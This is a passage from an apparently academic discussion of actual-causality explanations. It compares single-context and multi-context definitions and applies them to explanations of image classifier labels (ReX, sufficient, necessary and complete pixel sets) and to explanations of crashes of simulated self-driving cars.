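Here K no longer represents anyone's uncertainty, since nobody looking at a photograph thinks that most of it might be black. An explanation of this kind is therefore the same for every listener. The covered images serve as structural contingencies, and the two coincide only because the context can set each pixel independently.

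K can still reflect what an expert knows. To explain why a brain scan shows no tumour, Chockler and Halpern suggest using only images in which the unsuspicious regions are blank, so that the explanation focuses on the suspicious ones. Alternatively, if tumours have a known minimum size, the explanation need only cite a grid of healthy pixels spaced too closely for any tumour to fit between them.

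### One blank image instead of every context

Chockler and colleagues replace K with a single context, u₀, in which the whole image is covered. Their explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original label when only those pixels are uncovered. They considered requiring the pixels to guarantee the label whatever values the other pixels take, but say this gives much less intuitive results.

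Chockler and colleagues consider the case where the blank image gets a different label from the original image. They prove that a set of pixels explains the original label exactly when covering those pixels is an actual cause of the blank image not getting that label.

In the forest fire examples, checking only the context (0,0) gives the same explanations as applying the revised definition to all four contexts. The dry forest takes one flame to burn and the wet forest takes two. An extra flame never puts a fire out, so whatever starts a fire from (0,0) also starts one from any other context. The staircase light is different because putting the upstairs switch up turns the light off if the downstairs switch is already up.

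Image classifiers are like the staircase light. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels from a photograph that a network labels "ladybug", the same label it gives the whole photograph. When they uncovered at most twenty more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The first set satisfies the single-context definition but does not guarantee the label in every partly covered version of the photograph.

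Even finding single-context explanations is co-NP-complete, so Chockler and colleagues' program, ReX, approximates them for image classifiers. It divides the image into four rectangles, tests which combinations keep the label, and subdivides those that do. After repeating this from twenty random starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and adds them in order to a blank image until the network gives the original label. The resulting pixels are always enough to produce the label on a blank image, but some may be unnecessary. On two of the three networks tested, the explanations averaged about 3% to 4% of the image, and on the third 14% to 22%. One photograph of a starfish had four separate explanations, each enough by itself to produce the label.

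### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler add a test that starts from the original photograph. They call a minimal set of pixels *sufficient* if uncovering it on a blank image restores the label, *necessary* if covering it in the original removes the label, and *complete* if it does both.

Because pixels don't affect one another, a necessary set is an actual cause of the label in the original image under the modified definition. In the two fire models with both flames present, the necessary sets likewise match the modified definition's causes, and the sufficient sets match the revised definition's explanations.

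A set of pixels that guarantees the label in every partly covered image must share at least one pixel with every necessary set. Otherwise, covering the necessary set would remove the label even though the first set was still fully visible. Kelly and Chockler point out that this overlap is not guaranteed for sets tested only on a blank image. A program could therefore report a sufficient set and a necessary set for the same label that have no pixels in common.

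Their photograph of a washbasin shows how little a sufficient set can establish. The table gives the network's output for different parts of the image.

| Part of the image shown | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | Washbasin | 0.6 |
| Sufficient set | Washbasin | 0.04 |
| Complete set | Washbasin | 0.757 |
| Everything except the complete set | Toilet seat | Not given |
| Complete set and adjustment pixels (82% of the image) | Washbasin | 0.6 |

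A network that chooses among a thousand labels can rank "washbasin" first with a confidence of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require an explanation to reach some fraction of the original confidence. The *adjustment pixels* bring the confidence to exactly its original level. In this example they lower it, although the network also labels them "washbasin" when given only those pixels.

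Kelly and Chockler ran these tests on three networks and three collections of photographs. With ReX's ranking of the pixels, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while complete sets that matched the original confidence covered about 53%. With rankings from two other explanation tools, LIME and Grad-CAM, these complete sets were similar in size (54% and 59%), but LIME's sufficient sets averaged 14% and Grad-CAM's ranged from 5% on one network to 61% on another.

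Their program is meant to approximate complete sets that work for every partial covering. But it stops once the uncovered pixels produce the label with enough confidence and the rest of the image doesn't produce it. At that point, it has tested the final set on only two images.

Kelly and Chockler also prove that checking sufficiency over many contexts is co-NP-complete, as it is for one context. Their proof relies on checking a smaller set of pixels against every context in K in polynomial time, which is possible only if K is small enough to list. Using one context is much faster in practice, because testing whether a set is sufficient then takes one run of the network.

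### Explaining crashes

Two papers from 2026 use the same approach to explain failures of software-controlled machines. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study a simulated self-driving car that crashes on a track with obstacles. Their neutral context is an empty track, and an explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when no others are present. They say that using a single context is a simplification, and that one could define explanations over a set of contexts instead.

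They had to decide what counts as the same crash, because removing an obstacle can make the car hit a different one, and the remaining obstacles then explain a crash that didn't happen. They count two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. They also limit explanations to obstacles that the car's sensor had detected.

Elimelech and colleagues compared search methods on 32 crashes. On tracks with fifteen obstacles, trying every set of detected obstacles took a median of 1,152 simulations and gave explanations with a median of three obstacles. A faster method used 200 random trials to rank the obstacles and then added them in order until the crash recurred. It took 207 simulations, but its explanations had a median of 7.5 obstacles. Removing the unnecessary obstacles reduced that median to three and raised the total to 399 simulations.

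Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, point out that these explanations help engineers reproduce a crash but not prevent it. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough for a crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. If only obstacle 3 is removed, the crash still happens because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, although those two would not produce it alone. They call this pair a *necessary explanation*. In Halpern's terms it is an actual cause of the crash, so engineers who want to prevent the crash need to find an actual cause instead of an explanation.

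They tested this on 1,500 simulated crashes across two driving simulators. Moving only the obstacles in necessary sets usually produced a crash-free scene closer to the original than the scenes two rival methods found.

Yaacov and colleagues say that a sufficient set of obstacles is enough to cause the failure even if the other obstacles change, but their definition covers only the case where the others are absent. A new obstacle might make the car steer away early and miss the ones in the set. Engineers who keep the sufficient set and rearrange everything else therefore have to run each new scene to see whether the car still crashes.

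Both papers treat the obstacles as independent, as the image papers do with pixels. Many other inputs affect one another, as a loan applicant's expenses affect their cash flow. For such inputs, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) compute causes exactly in models with up to 28 variables in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. In a case study of a US food-assistance programme, ignoring the dependencies more than doubled the median number of causes reported, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model. They call their results "causal explanations", but they compute actual causes in one fixed context, without a set of contexts K.

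### What a sample of contexts can establish

An incomplete search undermines a causal claim less than an explanation, because a causal claim needs only one witness. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) use this in *Searching for Actual Causes*, where their polynomial-time search follows only the interventions that seem closest to cancelling the effect. The search can miss causes, or report a cause that contains a smaller one, but in a deterministic model every dependence it finds is real.

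A single context in K that fails the test refutes EX1(b), so checking contexts one by one proves the condition only if it covers all of K. But if 299 contexts drawn at random from K all pass, one can be 95% confident that the contexts that fail have a total probability below 1%. This holds however many variables the model has. Such a sample justifies calling the candidate sufficient with probability 0.99, as in a partial explanation, but not sufficient in every context.

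A blank image or an empty track is not a random draw from K, so passing the test there doesn't support such an estimate. The test shows only that these pixels produce the label on a black background, or that these obstacles cause the crash on an otherwise empty track. It shows more only if adding other pixels or obstacles can never undo the outcome.
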